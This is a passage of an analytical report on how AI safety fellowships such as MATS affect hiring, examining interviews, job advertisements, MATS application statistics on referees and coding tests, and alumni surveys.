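In 2023, Hobbhahn thought that connections helped somewhat in safety hiring, but that the person best suited to the job usually got it. He had applied for several jobs the year before and received some rejections, and had since conducted perhaps 70 to 100 interviews for Apollo Research.

He found interviews more informative than he had expected, and argued that it is very hard to fake being a good machine-learning engineer for 60 minutes. He also imagined two candidates for an interpretability job with similar educations and equally interesting ideas, only one of whom had spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. The project lets an employer judge that candidate's skill, and also shows that they finish things and probably enjoy the subject.

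Some of Hobbhahn's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He says that whenever he learned who had gotten a job he wanted, it was immediately clear that they were a better fit. But by then he knew the employer had chosen them, and it's easy to find reasons for a decision that has already been made. He also often knew the successful candidate already. He says this is because the field is small, but it would also happen if employers mostly hired people they knew. And an interviewer sees only how the people they hire turn out, so Hobbhahn couldn't check whether he had been right to reject the others.

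His disagreement with MATS's interviewees may be partly about which skills matter. An hour of questions can show whether someone understands machine learning, but not whether they will notice four months into a project that it isn't working and think of a better one.

Hobbhahn also attributed employers' selectivity to the number of good applicants, which he said let them choose people who could contribute almost immediately. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, also from 2023, he estimated that many more candidates met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire. MATS's interviewees, by contrast, said they had no choice but to be selective. More supervisors would help under either explanation by creating more places, but as long as good applicants outnumbered places, employers would still have little reason to take someone who needed training.

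Apollo's later hiring process fits Hobbhahn's views. Apollo Research's 2025 job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, welcomes self-taught applicants and doesn't require a formal background. Candidates have a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews on tasks close to the job, and a final interview with Hobbhahn. Applicants Apollo doesn't know therefore get several chances to show what they can do, although the process takes much less time than a fellowship.

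Nanda also trusts tests more than CVs. In a reply to Hobbhahn, he wrote that choosing people by their CVs is very unreliable and tends to favor those with obvious credentials. He learned far more from the ten-hour task in his MATS application, and accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper. But he was choosing fellows, not employees, and when he hired Josh Engels, he already knew Engels's work.

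In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that frontier companies care most about engineering skill and research ability, especially if a candidate has already proved them. He called a paper a "portable credential" because good work counts wherever it was done, but only if people have enough time to recognize that it is good. When they don't, they look for shortcuts, such as a PhD from a prestigious lab. It also helps if people at the company already know and like the candidate's work, so he recommends writing to them or meeting them at conferences.

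On this view, a mentor at the lab or a well-known program could help by getting someone to read the paper, even if the paper's quality then decides the outcome. The program's name may not help much with Nanda himself, who said he often finds a real contribution to a paper or a software library more interesting than membership in a particular lab. He was talking about emails from strangers, but he may well feel the same about job applications.

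### What advertisements ask for

Advertisements for fellowships and jobs serve different purposes, even when they look alike. Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, and that it cares much more about their research ability than their credentials. A program meant to bring people into the field can ask for less than an employer filling a permanent post.

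Anthropic's advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for a full-time job and is probably from 2025 or later, since it mentions Claude 4. The AI Security Institute's advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, with a deadline of September 30, 2026, is for a team that tries to get around the safeguards on AI models. The table compares these jobs with those on Bloom's team and at Apollo.

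| Job | Papers | Other experience |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | An advantage, but not among the main criteria | Significant engineering experience, some empirical AI research, some familiarity with safety research |
| AI Security Institute, Model Transparency | Visible work required, but blog posts and other public work count too | For scientists, hands-on research with language models and good research taste |
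| AI Security Institute, Misuse Red Team | Peer-reviewed papers at top venues among the main criteria | Hands-on research with language models, ability to work independently |
| Apollo Research, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* | Not mentioned, but a record of excellent scientific writing required | Empirical research on evaluations or related subjects, strong software engineering |

At Anthropic, papers are optional even for the full-time job. A fellowship could provide some AI research experience and some familiarity with safety, two of the main things the company asks for. It's much less likely to provide significant engineering experience, so a physicist who did well as a fellow might still fall short. Google DeepMind also put engineering first when it advertised for a new applied interpretability team, describing its ideal candidate as someone with machine-learning engineering experience.

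At the UK institute, a fellow with a good blog post and no paper could meet the requirement for visible work on Bloom's team, but would look weaker to the Misuse Red Team. In its advertisement, the Misuse Red Team does describe its list as examples of expertise and says it will consider junior candidates. The institute has to judge applicants in an open competition against its published criteria, so these differences probably matter more than they would at a private company.

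None of the four job advertisements asks for a recommendation from someone the employer knows. This is only weak evidence that employers don't care about recommendations, because advertisements are meant to attract strangers, and an employer that preferred its staff's former fellows would be unlikely to say so. Anthropic, Apollo and Bloom's team all encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion.

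### Complaints about fellowship graduates

Constellation says the organizations it hosts consistently look for strategic thinking and agency, and that even candidates from established safety programs often don't have enough of either for a full-time job. Strategic thinking includes working out what the field most needs, and agency includes taking responsibility for a problem without waiting for instructions.

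Constellation made this complaint while advertising a new part of Astra designed to teach these skills, so it had a reason to emphasize the problem. But employers told MATS something similar about fellows who do well only under close supervision. If the complaint is true of many fellows, a program's name might get someone an interview but wouldn't be enough for an offer.

For governance jobs, the most common gap MATS heard about was that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how policy gets made. Employers said people learn this mainly by working in or with government, and they thought a placement in a congressional office or an agency was much more useful than a policy project done in isolation. A reference from a technical mentor probably wouldn't reassure them that a candidate understands government.

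### Stated reasons and real decisions

Managers may not know exactly why they hire people. A manager who has hired three excellent former fellows on a colleague's advice will naturally trust recommendations, and may forget the recommended candidate who did badly.

MATS also has an interest in the answer. Its report calls fellowships crucial to hiring and ends with an appeal for donations to its next program. The report thanks three funders for supporting MATS but doesn't say whether they were among the funders interviewed. It does include some findings that are unflattering to fellowships, such as that labs fill many safety jobs internally and that some employers would like a four-week trial that produces less research. The complaint that three months is too short also reflects poorly on a program whose main phase lasts 12 weeks, although it helps justify the extension.

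Employers might also prefer people they know because they aren't good at assessing strangers, though they are less likely to admit this. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a separate set of 25 interviews, mostly with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. In a comment on the article, a reader argued that the staff who do the hiring often have no expertise in it and aren't sure what a good candidate looks like, so they become afraid of making a mistake and choose people they already know. If so, some employers could hire more strangers just by getting better at assessing them, even without more senior researchers to supervise the new staff.

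## What MATS application records show about references, tests and papers

MATS mentors face a choice much like a hiring manager's. They have references, test results and papers from applicants they mostly don't know, and they decide whom they want to work with. Many mentors work for organizations that fellows hope to join. The records also cover the applicants whom mentors turned down, who are missing from testimonials.

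But the records cover fellowship admissions, not hiring. A mentor who chooses badly loses a few hours a week for one summer, and MATS pays the stipend. An employer risks much more, so it may want stronger or different evidence.

### An unsigned analysis

Almost all the figures come from 31 analyses dated May 10, in which MATS (2026) used data on five cohorts to help plan its autumn round. The analyses aren't on MATS's main website and have no named author. They mention someone called Sanyu who used AI to label applicants' referees. This is presumably the program manager described in MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* as running the application process, so the analyses probably come from inside MATS. The technical notes also cite a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent may have done some of the work.

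The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which are probably more reliable. For example, the text describes referees from government as a bad sign, but mentors ranked applicants with such referees more often than other applicants. The number of finalists on the main research track also varies, from 638 in one analysis to 791 in another. Nobody outside MATS seems to have checked the calculations, so the results are most useful where they agree with other evidence.

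### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

For the summer 2026 cohort, a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed. Language models then graded the remaining applicants' materials in more detail. On the empirical track, for people who run experiments, this produced a central score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills.

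In the third stage, mentors considered 804 finalists, gave some of them interviews or work tests, and ranked the 189 they wanted. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Being ranked shows that at least one mentor or group of mentors wanted the applicant, whereas offers also depend on the number of places.

### Referees from safety organizations

MATS tells applicants that its strongest candidates have "credible references", and each applicant could name two referees. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization, and 7.2% of everyone else, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*

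A small part of this gap comes from people who left the process early. The records show no referee for 412 applicants, and mentors ranked only three of them. Without these people, the 7.2% rises to 8.9%.

A bigger problem is that anyone with a referee at a safety organization has probably worked in safety already. They may have done a relevant project, have code to show and know which research questions a mentor cares about. A mentor could choose them for any of this without looking at the reference. The analysis also uses only the referee's workplace, so a lukewarm reference counts the same as an enthusiastic one. MATS describes the referee's workplace as an easy way to tell whether someone is in the field.

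MATS used AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well this information distinguished ranked finalists from unranked ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked finalist scores higher on a given measure than a randomly chosen unranked one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Among finalists on the empirical track, the AUC for having a safety referee was 0.568, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.533 to 0.607.

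As a predictor of who gets ranked, having a safety referee is barely better than guessing, partly because few applicants have one, so most pairs of ranked and unranked applicants are ties. Among all applicants, 26% of those ranked had one, compared with 10% of those not ranked, which gives an AUC of 0.58. Even if no unranked applicant had had one, the AUC would have been only 0.63. Having a safety referee may therefore be fairly informative about the few applicants who have one, but it can't help a mentor choose among the many who don't.

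The AUC among finalists rose to 0.629 when the calculation included everything the analysis recorded about referees. But the calculation left out the central score and the test results, so it doesn't show whether a referee helps one of two otherwise equal finalists.

The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant listed hardly predicted who got ranked. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives an AUC of 0.525 for this count. The count treats a short course like a selective fellowship, so it doesn't show whether attending a selective program predicts ranking. A fault in the application form also made the details of particular programs unreliable, so the analysis couldn't test whether a well-known program helped.

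### Applicants whom a mentor had already trained

One mentor, who runs a separate selection process, had trained 23 of the applicants. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of the 23 failed the central screening. Mentors still ranked eight of those 14, but none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed the screening.

The comparison exaggerates the value of knowing a mentor, because most of those 892 people never reached a mentor and had almost no chance of being ranked. A fairer comparison uses only the nine trainees who passed the screening. Mentors ranked five of them (56%), compared with 19% of all empirical finalists. The trainees may also have been unusually able, since the mentor had presumably picked them from a larger group. And if that same mentor ranked them, the result reflects the opinion of one person who had seen their work and doesn't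 measure the effect of a recommendation to someone else.

### Whether fellows with safety referees do better

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tested whether having a referee from a safety organization predicted good work after admission. It used mentors' ratings, out of ten, of 86 fellows from the previous cohort.

| Where a referee works | Share ranked, summer 2026: with such a referee | Share ranked: without | Mentor rating, previous cohort: with such a referee | Mentor rating: without |
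|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6% | 7.2% | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| Government or policy | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.30 | 7.45 |
| University, AI | 11.3% | 7.1% | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 10.3% | 8.4% | 7.44 | 7.44 |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | 7.19 | 7.52 |
| University, other science | 9.7% | 8.3% | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% | 7.15 | 7.46 |

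The 32 fellows with a safety referee scored about a third of a point higher than the other 54. Judging by how widely ratings in that cohort varied, the margin of error is about half a point, so there may be no real difference. Fellows with a referee from academic AI scored half a point lower than the rest, although mentors had ranked such applicants more often than others in the summer round. With seven comparisons and so few people, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

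For 59 of the fellows, MATS also had application reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical skill and motivation to work on safety. These scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and the figure was still 18.3% after adding whether the fellow had a safety referee.

Reviewers may already have noticed whatever such a referee indicates about an applicant, or such a referee may indicate nothing about later performance. Fifty-nine people are too few to tell. Either way, the result is little evidence against hiring managers' stated preference for a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, because MATS tested where the referee worked and not what they said.

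### The coding test

Earlier MATS applicants took CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that employers also use. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes reusing a result from an application to Anthropic. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that test scores predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78. This result is partly circular, since the people choosing fellows could probably see the scores.

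The test didn't predict how mentors later rated the fellows. The correlations in the three cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort had both scores. The combined correlation is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so a strong positive relationship among the admitted fellows is unlikely.

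MATS concluded that it should drop the test or rely on it less. But a test can be good at keeping out unsuitable people and still fail to predict who does best among those admitted. One reason is restricted range, meaning that if nearly everyone admitted can code well, the differences in their scores may not matter much. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed.

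The relationship between coding scores and later performance can weaken even if the program admits people with every coding score, as *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests* points out. Suppose applicants get one, two or three points for coding and the same for research judgment, with equally many people at each combination, and their later performance is the sum of the two. Among all applicants, the best coders average 5 and the worst average 3. If the program admits everyone with a total of at least 4, the worst coders who get in all have three points for research judgment, so they average 4, while the best coders still average 5. Selection has halved the gap, even though coding still contributes just as much to performance.

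MATS has a little evidence that its coding test finds people whom mentors want. It advanced 14 applicants to mentors because their coding scores were in the top 10%, and mentors ranked five of them. Among applicants who had advanced in the usual way, mentors ranked none of the 14 with the lowest central scores. MATS still included a three-to-five-hour coding assessment in its winter 2027 round, though it may not have been the same test.

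Universities have had a similar experience with the GRE, a standardized test for graduate school. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that GRE scores didn't predict which doctoral students at Vanderbilt would publish more first-author papers. The researchers, too, could follow only students who had been admitted.

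### Tests of research work

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream that gives applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, about the closest thing in these records to a lab's own hiring test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 applicants completed the task. The six who got offers from the stream averaged about 32 points, and the 80 it rejected after the test averaged 22. Neither MATS's central score nor the coding test clearly predicted scores on the task, but all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the problem of restricted range applies here too. Mentors still ranked 29% of the 80, presumably for other streams, so someone who does badly on one lab's test may still suit another team.

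A separate test asked finalists to evaluate an imaginary research project. Mentors ranked 47% of the top-scoring group and 12% of the bottom-scoring group, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* But the test was optional for each stream, and those who took it had higher central scores than those who didn't. Another 24 applicants, whom MATS flagged for misusing AI on the test, scored about as well as the top group, but mentors ranked only three of them. As AI makes good test scores easier to get, employers may also care more about whether they can trust how a candidate got one.

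### Papers before and after the fellowship

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the strongest predictor in the application of whether fellows in two cohorts published afterwards. This is unsurprising, since people who have finished papers before tend to finish more. The result gives employers who want papers a reason to look at past ones, but it doesn't show that mentors or employers prefer applicants who have published.

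Predictions using all the application information together are also less accurate than their AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 suggest, because MATS calculated those AUCs on the same people it had used to build the models. One cohort had only 21 people, and a model that uses several pieces of information about so few people can fit chance patterns that won't recur. The confidence interval for that cohort's AUC ran from 0.56 to 0.97.

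In one earlier cohort, 31 of 33 fellows had at least one publication by the time of the analysis. In the latest cohort it covered, 12 of 87 fellows did, but they had had only about six months to publish. Many fellows look for work during those months, when an employer may have only a draft and the mentor's opinion to judge them by.

### How much a mentor's rating can tell an employer

Everything MATS knew about applicants explained only 8% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after that. Employers who prefer to see someone work before hiring them could take this as support, but the ratings themselves may be unreliable.

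Mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. A single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these four scores, according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences judgments about their specific qualities. Some of the overlap could be real, since a fellow who understands the field well may also run better experiments.

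Supervisors may also be too kind to people they have worked with. In *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects*, McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues (2004) found a gap of about half a grade between supervisors' and other markers' marks for 399 medical students, despite a detailed marking sheet. At MATS, reviewers graded the research plans that fellows wrote during the program, and these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts. If two assessments of the same fellow agree this little, no reference or test could predict both well.

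Employers asked for a structured evaluation. If mentors completed it in the same way, an employer would learn little more from its separate scores than from a single score. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in four cohorts, so an employer would also need to know whether an 8 was unusual for the mentor who gave it.

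## What fellows say helped them find work

MATS asked its alumni in 2024 and again in 2025 what had helped them find work. Both times, the most common answer was that the program had made them more skilled, and a better résumé was nearly as common. But many alumni didn't reply, and nobody asked the employers whether they agreed.

### The 2024 survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received 72 replies (a 46% response rate) and published the results that October as *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. The results reflect an earlier job market, when Anthropic, for example, had no fellows of its own yet.

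Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, which roughly means giving AI systems the right aims or keeping them safe if they have the wrong ones. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since MATS, 54% had applied for a job and gotten past the first round of interviews. Of those in this group who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

These figures suggest that some alumni found work without an ordinary application. About 39 people got past a first round, and if 64% of them accepted an offer, that makes 25. But around 35 people were working or interning on alignment. Some of the other ten or so may have started their own organizations, and some may have gone straight to work for a mentor. (The gap could also be smaller than this, because people who gave no details may have accepted offers more often than those who did.)

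MATS also asked what had helped alumni in these hiring rounds. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, at 49%, followed by "legible career capital", at 38%, meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognize, which could include the program's name, a paper or both. Only 8% said MATS hadn't contributed. The percentages probably refer to the 39 people who got past a first round. If so, 19 named skills and 15 named career capital, a difference too small to show which mattered more.

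Alumni also said that MATS had made them more likely to apply for these jobs. A fellow who would not otherwise have applied to a lab has a better chance of working there, even if the lab's opinion of them hasn't changed. Explanations based only on what employers respond to leave out this effect.

A few alumni thought they had lost something by joining the program. One former machine-learning engineer would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder than in the faster, higher-level work at MATS. This person may have become a stronger candidate for research jobs but a weaker one for engineering jobs.

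When MATS asked alumni about the value of each part of the program, 82% said their peers were either the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The question wasn't about jobs, so the results don't show that peers help fellows get hired more than mentors do. Employers rarely ask one fellow for a reference on another, so alumni probably had learning, friendship and collaboration in mind. Peers matter more directly to people who start organizations together.

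### Who still wanted help finding work

In the same survey, 39% of alumni said they would benefit from job recommendations. MATS said it had held a career fair in each of its past four programs, but concluded that it could still do more to help alumni find jobs.

Many of these alumni probably never had a career fair, so this isn't good evidence that fairs don't work. MATS was about to start its seventh program when it published the survey, so "the past four programs" presumably means the third to the sixth. The survey covered the first four, which means only the third and fourth cohorts would have had a fair.

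"Job recommendations" is also ambiguous. Some alumni may have wanted to hear about suitable vacancies, for which a newsletter would be enough. Others may have wanted a mentor or colleague to recommend them to an employer. MATS seems to have had vacancies in mind, since it responded by talking about job opportunities.

Even more alumni, 46%, wanted to be connected with research collaborators, although 63% had already met at least one through MATS. Someone doing independent research may need a collaborator more urgently than a job ad, and a collaborator can later become a referee. One person had been applying for years to any safety job that fit their constraints, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt they could have much impact.

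### How much the missing replies matter

The survey was answered by 46% of alumni, and 49% of those who answered were working or interning on alignment. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from about 23%, if none of those who didn't answer were, to about 77%, if all of them were.

The true share is probably in the lower half of this range. Alumni who left the field have less reason to answer a survey from a safety program, and some may not want to report that things didn't work out. If the alumni who didn't respond were half as likely as the others to have such a job, the share would be about 36%. But someone with a demanding new job at a lab may also ignore the survey, so the true share could be above 49%.

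The same method gives a range of 25% to 79% for the share who had gotten past a first round of interviews. There is no good way to narrow this range without finding the missing people. Arb Research did something like this for AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams work with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used survey data but also tracked what participants went on to do, and estimated that 5–10% of them plausibly become safety researchers. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, though the result is not flattering. The camp is much shorter and more introductory than MATS.

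Missing replies could also skew the survey's results on what helped alumni find work. If fellows hired by their mentors stay close to MATS and nearly always reply, while those who found jobs through open applications lose touch, the survey would overstate the importance of mentors. It could also understate it, since fellows who already have everything they need from their mentors may ignore emails from program staff.

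### The 2025 survey and the problem of grouping

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, apparently an internal document from May, analyzes 106 of them, leaving out people whose latest cohort was too early for MATS to have their application records. Alumni could name more than one way the program had helped them. Increased skill was named by 32, a stronger résumé by 30, professional connections by 24, a reference from their mentor by 21, one-to-one support from MATS staff by 13, and something else by 6.

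Skills were the most common single answer, but MATS wrote in the text that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often than network and credentialing effects. This makes sense only if one combines several answers and compares the total with skills alone. Connections, résumés and mentors' references together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skills.

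The 75 mentions may come from fewer than 75 people. The 106 alumni gave 126 answers, so some gave more than one, and anyone who named both a connection and a reference is counted twice. The table shows how many people each grouping could represent.

| What alumni credited | Mentions | Fewest people this could be | Most people this could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased skill | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 | 30 | 30 |
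| Connections or mentor's reference | 45 | 24 | 45 |
| Stronger résumé or mentor's reference | 51 | 30 | 51 |
| Stronger résumé, connections or mentor's reference | 75 | 30 | 75 |

If the same people tended to choose all the answers about contacts and credentials, as few as 30 people could have chosen any of them, slightly fewer than the 32 who named skills. This is unlikely, but we would need the individual replies to rule it out. The counts also depend on how MATS divided up the list, which had one answer for "research/technical skill" but separate answers for connections and references. If MATS had listed research skill and technical skill separately, skills might have received 50 mentions with no change in anyone's opinion.

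Fellows mentioned a mentor's reference least often of the four main answers, but this probably understates how much mentors help. A mentor who hires a fellow doesn't need to write a reference. Some fellows may not know that their mentor spoke to a hiring manager, and others might reasonably count a mentor's introduction to an employer as a professional connection. Mentors also taught many of the skills and helped write the papers that strengthened fellows' résumés.

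The 2025 survey doesn't independently confirm the 2024 one, because its respondents came from every cohort back to the first, and some may have answered both. Alumni who applied in the early years would also be recalling events from several years before. Skills came out ahead of résumés by only two people in 2025 and perhaps four in 2024. Neither survey justifies concluding that skills matter most, and it would be a bigger mistake to conclude that they matter least.

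MATS warns that more engaged and successful alumni were more likely to choose to take part, and suggests treating the survey as an upper bound on the program's benefits. That is sensible for the total benefit, but it doesn't help rank the answers, since an enthusiastic alum might exaggerate all of them. The same analysis has an undefined column about frontier labs. It can't be a simple count of people employed at labs, because in most cohorts it overlaps almost completely with a column about AI safety organizations.

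### What mentors expected in 2024

For one MATS cohort, we can compare mentors' predictions about their fellows' careers with what happened. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors what each fellow could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Of the 56 fellows they assessed, mentors thought 23 (41%) could probably get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, 43 (77%) could probably publish a first-author paper at a top conference, and nine (16%) could probably found a new safety research organization.

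The fellows were less confident. At the end of the program, over 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in safety research, the most common obstacle they named. Some mentioned problems that a mentor might have helped with, such as a lack of recommendation letters and senior contacts. One doubted that labs would look past their résumé, and another hadn't had time to practice for coding interviews.

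Funding had also become a bigger worry during the program. MATS suggested that this might be because fewer mentors hired their fellows immediately afterwards than in the previous summer. That guess implies that mentors had hired fellows directly often enough for staff to notice a decline.

Fifty fellows then applied for the extension, and 36 took part from April 1 to July 25, 2024. Each needed money from an outside funder, as well as the usual endorsement from a mentor and a good research plan. MATS surveyed 16 of them near the end of the extension and 18 about five months after it ended.

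About 75% of the MATS cohort published their results as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed papers, but describes it once as a share of the whole cohort and once as a share of those who published. If the second description is right, about 43% of the cohort had a peer-reviewed paper.

Their job searches went less well. Most had hoped to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and succeeded, although several had tried. One person joined a frontier lab, but in a technical job unrelated to safety. Of the 18 people who answered the later survey, six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs, and three (17%) had no job, which MATS defined as having no paid position or program.

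MATS gives conflicting figures for the share working at established safety organizations, 6% in the summary and about 17% in the text. Out of 18 people, that is either one person or three. The unemployment figure is also uncertain. The rate among all 36 fellows would be 8% if everyone who didn't reply had found a job, and 58% if none of them had.

### Why the forecast and the outcome don't match up exactly

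If 41% of the 18 respondents had gotten offers from lab safety teams, that would be about seven people. MATS found no clear success, which makes the mentors look far too optimistic, but the comparison is unfair to them in several ways.

The mentors predicted what fellows could do if they wanted to, but some fellows wanted to do something else. Two of those who went into PhDs had made a PhD their first choice. The forecast also covered a year from the middle of the program, and MATS collected the later answers by early December, a couple of months before that year ended. Hiring at a large company can easily take that long.

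The two groups also contained different people. A fellow who took a lab job in March would have had little reason to join an extension in April, so the extension may have missed the fellows who found work fastest. This would make its results look worse than the whole cohort's. Requiring a mentor's endorsement would have the opposite effect, because it excluded fellows whom mentors thought less highly of.

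MATS could compare a fellow's plans with their later job only if it knew both. The two surveys received 34 replies in total, and there were 36 fellows, so it's possible that nobody answered both. MATS evidently matched some people, perhaps through interviews, but it doesn't say how many. "No clear case" could therefore mean none out of ten or none out of four. If ten fellows each had a 41% chance of success, the probability that none succeeded would be about 0.5%. With four fellows it would be 12%, which is unlikely but not very surprising.

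Mentors may be better at predicting research than hiring. Their 77% for top-conference papers is at least roughly similar to the 57% who published a peer-reviewed paper of any kind, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. Mentors can see whether a project is going well and have a good idea of what reviewers like. They are less likely to know how many people their own lab will hire next year, let alone how many others will apply. MATS blamed the fellows' difficulties partly on a shortage of safety jobs.

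### Papers weren't enough, and neither were endorsements

The extension's results show that a paper wasn't enough to get a lab job in 2024. Many of these fellows had published, and most had wanted to work at a lab, but hardly any of those who replied were at one. Even if every respondent at an established safety organization had a peer-reviewed paper, most fellows with such papers must have been doing something else.

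Papers may still have helped. MATS doesn't report whether fellows who published did better than those who didn't. About a quarter of the fellows published nothing, so all three unemployed respondents could have been among them. Timing may also have mattered. A paper submitted by the May deadline to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would normally get a decision in September, leaving its author only two or three months to use an acceptance in applications before MATS asked about jobs.

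The same evidence counts against the other explanations. All 36 fellows had the program's name on their CVs and a mentor's endorsement for the extension, so these weren't enough to get a fellow hired either. But endorsing someone for a few more months of research is much weaker than telling one's own lab to hire them, and mentors may have endorsed fellows they wouldn't have recommended for a job.

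Mentors were also less involved during the extension, when many fellows finished the work they could show to others. Research managers took over some of the mentors' role. An employer who asked a mentor about those months might therefore have learned less than they would expect from the project's listed supervisor.

Fellows themselves thought engineering was a large part of the problem. At least 60% of the 16 who answered the first extension survey worried about whether they were technically ready for the jobs they wanted, and the concerns MATS listed included top labs' requirements for three to five years of engineering experience. At the end of the main program, the most common obstacle had been a lack of publications. The two surveys asked different people in different ways, but the results are what one would expect if fellows can finish a paper during a four-month extension but still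 lack the years of engineering experience that top labs require.

Between 30% and 50% also had concerns about visas or location. MATS thought some fellows had lacked a backup plan or enough technical skill and research experience, and that others had struggled to move from a supervised program into industry. It had no organized career coaching at the time, and called the three cases of unemployment a partial failure in how it prepared people to leave.

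Of the fellows who had aimed for a safety organization, one clearly succeeded. This fellow believed the job "probably only happened because of MATS" but didn't say which part of MATS was responsible.

### What other programs' participants say

Few other programs publish surveys about what helped people get hired. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning for safety work, surveyed all 26 people who completed the course in June 2026. It asked them what was the most valuable thing they had gained and counted the themes in their answers. Skills and knowledge came up 18 times, personal connections 12 times, confidence five times and better career prospects or direction four times.

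Every ARENA participant answered, in their own words instead of choosing from a list, so these results avoid two problems with the MATS surveys. But ARENA is a taught course with no long research project under a mentor, so we would expect participants to mainly value what it taught them. It also surveyed them on the last day, before most knew what employers would think.

Six participants in an ARENA course had full-time safety jobs lined up by the end of it, but ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before the course began. Without that detail, readers would probably have credited the course with placing almost a quarter of its participants within five weeks. Another six were going through hiring processes, and ARENA says two of these processes came about directly because the participants were based at its London office. Those two cases are better evidence than the six offers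 that being around employers helps, although neither person had a job yet.

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has surveyed people at labs and other safety organizations, along with some promising people at an early stage. It asked them, without suggesting any answers, to list the four most important influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% of respondents in 2023 named at least one program or organization that the funder's capacity-building team supported. University groups were named most often, at 25%.

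Open questions like this are less likely to suggest an answer, and people could name a partner or their own curiosity. But a student group that introduced someone to AI safety in their first year may have changed their career without affecting any employer's decision to hire them. The survey also included many people who already had safety jobs, and others may have joined the same student groups without ever finding one.

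ERA, a fellowship that has supported more than 200 people, publishes testimonials instead of counts. At least five of the twelve on its *Alumni outcomes* page mention networks, connections or introductions to experts. One fellow from 2023 praises the people they met there, then says it is "highly likely" that they wouldn't have their current job without the fellowship. Another says ERA gave them the time and legitimacy to speak to experts, which suggests that a program's name can help fellows make contacts as well as impress recruiters. ERA chose which testimonials to publish, as MATS did for its homepage.

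### What fellows can and can't know

A fellow who gets a job sees only part of the employer's decision. They know they understood the technical questions better than they would have a year earlier, so they may credit their skills. They don't hear the hiring manager call their mentor or see the applications that a recruiter rejected for lack of a familiar name. When fellows report what helped them, they will therefore tend to favor causes they experienced directly over those they couldn't see.

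Fellows also have to imagine what would have happened without the program. In the 2024 survey, a respondent from Timaeus, a research organization founded by alumni, found the program's influence very hard to judge and guessed that it had sped up the research agenda by more than a year. A respondent from Cadenza Labs, another new organization, thought Cadenza probably wouldn't have existed without the program. Even founders can't be sure, though they are in a better position to answer than people who were hired, because they made the decision themselves.

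*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticizes the 2024 survey for combining "possibly" and "probably" into a single category when it asked what would have happened without MATS. MATS reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened otherwise, but someone who says "possibly" may think there was only a 20% chance that the program mattered. The audit also notes that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into the field, although being willing to do safety research unpaid doesn't guarantee a job.

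Gratitude may affect the answers too. The program that sends the survey has often paid the respondent's rent, introduced them to friends and perhaps supported their next grant. Most people in that position would hesitate to say that the program made no difference.

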